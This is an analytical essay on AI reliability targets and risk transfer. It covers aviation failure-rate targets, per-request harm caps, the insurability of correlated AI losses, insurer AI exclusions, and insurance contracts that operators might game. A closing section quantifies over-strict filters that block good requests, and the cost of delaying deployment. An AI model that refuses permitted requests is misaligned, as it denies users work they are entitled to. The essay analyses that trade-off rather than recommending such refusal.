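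Aviation regulators start from a target for the whole aircraft, which the International Federation of Airworthiness gives as less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in ten million flight hours. If a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each may occur at most once in a billion flight hours.

Aircraft designers must assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however unlikely the failure, according to the training firm Sassofia (2024). *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), guidance from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, extends this assumption to further failures on the same flight, unless the combination is extremely improbable. An AI developer could adopt the same rule by assuming that the model will at some point produce the worst possible output, and designing its permissions and backups to prevent that output from causing a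 disaster.

Aviation also distinguishes the risk to one aircraft from the risk to a fleet. In the European guidance that Sassofia reproduces, a "remote" failure is unlikely to happen to a given aircraft in its lifetime but may happen several times across all aircraft of that type. A chatbot failure can likewise be unlikely to affect a given user but routine for the provider. If an hour of chatbot use involved 20 requests, one failure in a billion hours would be one in 20 billion requests. At that rate, a service with a billion requests a day would still have about 18 failures a year.

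Rules for AI can make failures less likely, but they mostly don't limit the number of failures per year or per billion requests. Developers' frontier-safety frameworks usually set thresholds for a model's capabilities, such as the ability to help somebody make a biological weapon, and specify safeguards for each threshold. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, defines catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from one incident. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", but the law gives no numerical probability. The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation and evidence of human oversight, among other things, for high-risk systems, as Leung and colleagues describe.

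### RADE's caps on critical failures

*RADE* proposes a limit on the probability of severe harm per request. It separates failures that people can reasonably price, such as a mistaken refund, from severe harms they can't, such as a grave clinical error. The expected cost of a request is the cost of computing, retries and human review, plus the probability of each priced failure times the damage it does. The operator considers only systems that keep the probability of every severe harm below a cap, and chooses the one with the highest value after costs.

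Suppose one model costs 1 cent per request and makes a $5 error 1% of the time, while another costs 3 cents and makes the same error 0.2% of the time. Including errors, the expected costs are 6 cents and 4 cents per request, so the second model is cheaper overall. But if the second model disclosed private medical records more often than the cap on such disclosures allowed, the operator would have to reject it regardless of the savings.

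*RADE* subtracts costs from value because dividing value by cost would favour systems that do little but do it cheaply. For example, one system might answer 20% of requests correctly at 1 cent per request, and another 90% at 10 cents. If a correct answer is worth $1, the first system returns 20 times its cost and the second only nine times. But after costs, the second is worth 80 cents per request and the first 19 cents.

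The framework gives no values for the caps and no statistical test for whether a system meets them. For a loose cap, an operator could use the rule of three. Showing that a system meets a cap of one failure in a million requests would take three million independent, correctly graded requests without a failure. A cap of one failure a year at a billion requests a day would take the three years of failure-free traffic calculated above. Under *RADE*, each cap should also hold for every affected group. For a group that sends 1% of the requests, collecting the same evidence would take about 300 years.

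A cap on the average failure rate also doesn't limit how many failures happen together. Of the two services compared earlier, one has 1,000 failures every day and the other has a million on one day in a thousand. Both average 1,000 failures a day, so both would meet the same cap. And if traffic grows tenfold, a per-request cap permits ten times as many failures. Limits on the yearly total and the worst day would be better targets, although they would be no easier to verify for very rare failures.

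Auditors could verify a fixed restriction, such as the payment limit mentioned earlier, more easily than a very low failure rate. This is a practical reason to favour prevention, as Nagaraj and Lee do for irreversible actions.

Operators also have an incentive to set loose caps and low prices for harm. *RADE* therefore recommends that they not set these alone, that they publish their reasons, and that they count damage to everyone affected, not only their own legal costs.

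### Why thousands of small claims can be worse than one large one

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies that each pay $1 million and have a 1% chance of a claim each year. If claims are independent, the insurer expects 100 a year and will rarely see more than 130. If every claim instead comes from a fault in one model that all the customers use, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion and otherwise owes nothing. The expected cost is $100 million a year in both cases, but an insurer collecting $120 million a year in premiums would need about 83 years to collect $10 billion.

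Insurers can cover one large loss more easily than many smaller ones because the policy limit caps it and several insurers can share it. In The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says that insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million but not thousands of smaller losses with a shared cause.

Hurricanes also produce thousands of claims at once, and insurers cover them. Leung and colleagues argue that a fault in a widely used model is harder to insure because it has no identifiable outside event and no obvious scale of severity, such as wind speed. They conclude that this risk does not meet three of the six usual conditions for insurability: losses are not independent, the largest possible loss has no clear limit, and customers wouldn't pay a premium high enough to cover the risk. They reviewed the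 public materials for 26 products, endorsements and exclusions as of May 2026 and found none that covered such losses across many insured firms.

They class hallucination, in which a model makes up information, as insurable and treat the losses it causes as independent. That seems too optimistic, because one of their own examples of a shared failure is an update that makes a model hallucinate on a certain kind of prompt, which would affect every firm that uses the model.

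Leung and colleagues compare six ways to spread the risk. They expect contracts in which providers compensate customers, and the use of several suppliers, to come first. Pools owned by the insured firms might follow, then pools of insurers, and then catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified event happens. That event is hard to choose, because a bond that pays out after a long outage would not compensate firms whose model stayed online but gave wrong answers.

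No AI disaster has yet created the political pressure for a government backstop. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that Congress should prepare one anyway, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which pools and caps the liability of American nuclear operators. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that private insurance limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates, but that the most catastrophic risks may need special arrangements, such as a mutual insurer owned by the developers.

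### Exclusions and new policies

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI instead. In late 2025, The Decoder reported that WR Berkley had proposed an exclusion for any claim resulting from the use of AI in any form. The wording, quoted in National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*, applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone, so a firm could lose cover because a supplier had used AI. The same article notes that very broad definitions might backfire on insurers, because courts interpret ambiguous wording in the customer's favour.

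Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, effective January 2026. In *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, Jergler (2026) describes three forms. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes reports that an insurance marketplace had found 4,078 state-level records of such exclusions by July 31, 2026, with 2,369 in force.

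Those records count filings with state regulators, not policies, and an insurer can file a form without using it. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, says that AIG and Chubb only have the option to use Verisk's exclusions. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* still describes the rollout as limited. In cyber insurance, Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) says that exclusions denying cover to victims of attacks by AI agents were not yet widespread in December 2026.

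Most AI losses therefore still fall under policies that don't mention AI. Aon estimates that such "silent" cover accounts for more than 90% of insured AI risk, according to Hindustan Times, which also reports that Verisk is considering further exclusions, including for AI agents. John Doyle, chief executive of Marsh, the largest insurance broker, warned in October 2026 that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh has an interest in wide cover because it negotiates on behalf of the firms that buy insurance.

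Other insurers are adding cover for AI, mostly with low limits. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times, while the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could. Cowbell plans to start selling a policy on January 1, 2027, for small and medium-sized American firms that use AI agents, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Infosecurity Magazine warns that a cyber policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim, and that some insurers exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers.

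An insurance exclusion moves the cost of a failure to the firm that used the AI, or to the victims if the firm can't pay, without preventing the failure. Insurers who do offer cover can reduce failures by requiring safeguards, and Hindustan Times notes that they often test a system in simulation before they insure it. But the venture capitalist David Sacks, a member of a White House AI task force, has suggested that an insurer could sometimes use a company's internal report of a safety problem to deny cover to its executives. That might make executives act on such reports or make employees less willing to write them.

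### Contracts for autonomous agents

In *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (June 2026), Chen proposes charging for each risky action as an agent takes it. Before the action happens, a program calculates the charge from the possible loss, and blocks the action or refers it to a person if the operator's budget is too small. The paper is about how operators might cheat.

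An operator can lower its charge by splitting an action into smaller ones. In Chen's example, an agent issues refunds, and the operator is charged half of any amount above $100 in each account. A $1,000 refund through one account costs the operator $450, but ten $100 refunds through ten accounts cost nothing. Chen would instead add up the refunds across all accounts the operator controls and charge half of the total, so the operator pays $500 either way.

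Operators might also gain from an unreliable model. If an agent's instruction is too garbled for the program to read, no risky action follows, and the operator would pay nothing under a naive contract. In one set of tests, about 36% of the instructions from the model Kimi-K2.5 were invalid. Chen would send such cases to a person and charge a fee.

Finally, an operator might tell the insurer it uses a reliable model but run a cheaper one. To deter this, the penalty must be at least the operator's gain divided by the chance of detection, so no penalty is large enough if the insurer can never detect the switch. For example, if switching saves $10,000 and the insurer detects it one time in ten, the penalty must be at least $100,000.

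Chen points out that a contract nobody can cheat may still cover an unsafe agent. Honest operators who share a model would still fail together. But with reliable declarations, an insurer would know how many of its customers depend on each model. It needs this count before it can limit its total exposure to any one model.

### The cost of being too strict

Strict limits also do harm, partly by refusing good requests. Suppose a system handles a billion requests a day and gives a bad reply to one in a million. A filter that catches 99% of bad replies but also blocks one good reply in 1,000 would prevent 990 failures a day and block about a million good replies. If each wrongly blocked reply costs the user 10 cents, the filter is worthwhile only if the average failure costs more than about $100. That would be easy to show for a filter that blocks instructions for making a weapon, but hard for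 one that catches spelling mistakes.

Delaying deployment matters most when the AI would replace a person or system that makes more mistakes. Suppose clinicians make a serious error in one case in 1,000 and an AI system in one in 10,000. With 100,000 cases a day, each day of delay means 90 more errors, or about 33,000 over a year. Another year of testing would be worthwhile only if it prevented more errors than that. A fair comparison would use the same cases and the same definition of a serious error, and include the mistakes clinicians make when they work with the AI.

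Average error rates don't show how errors cluster. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* notes that an employee's bad email reaches one customer, while a bad chatbot answer may reach thousands. Suppose the AI system also has a shared fault on one day in 1,000 that makes it wrong in 20% of cases. It would then average about 30 errors a day, still far fewer than the clinicians' 100. But if hospitals can correct up to 200 errors a day before they cause permanent harm, the clinicians would cause almost no permanent harm, while the AI would cause an average of about 20 cases a day, all on days with the fault.

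Keeping the clinicians would avoid that harm, but a cheaper safeguard might too. If an update caused the fault and the fault appeared on the update's first day, trying each update on 1% of cases first would cut that day's errors from 20,000 to about 210, and the hospitals could correct nearly all of them.
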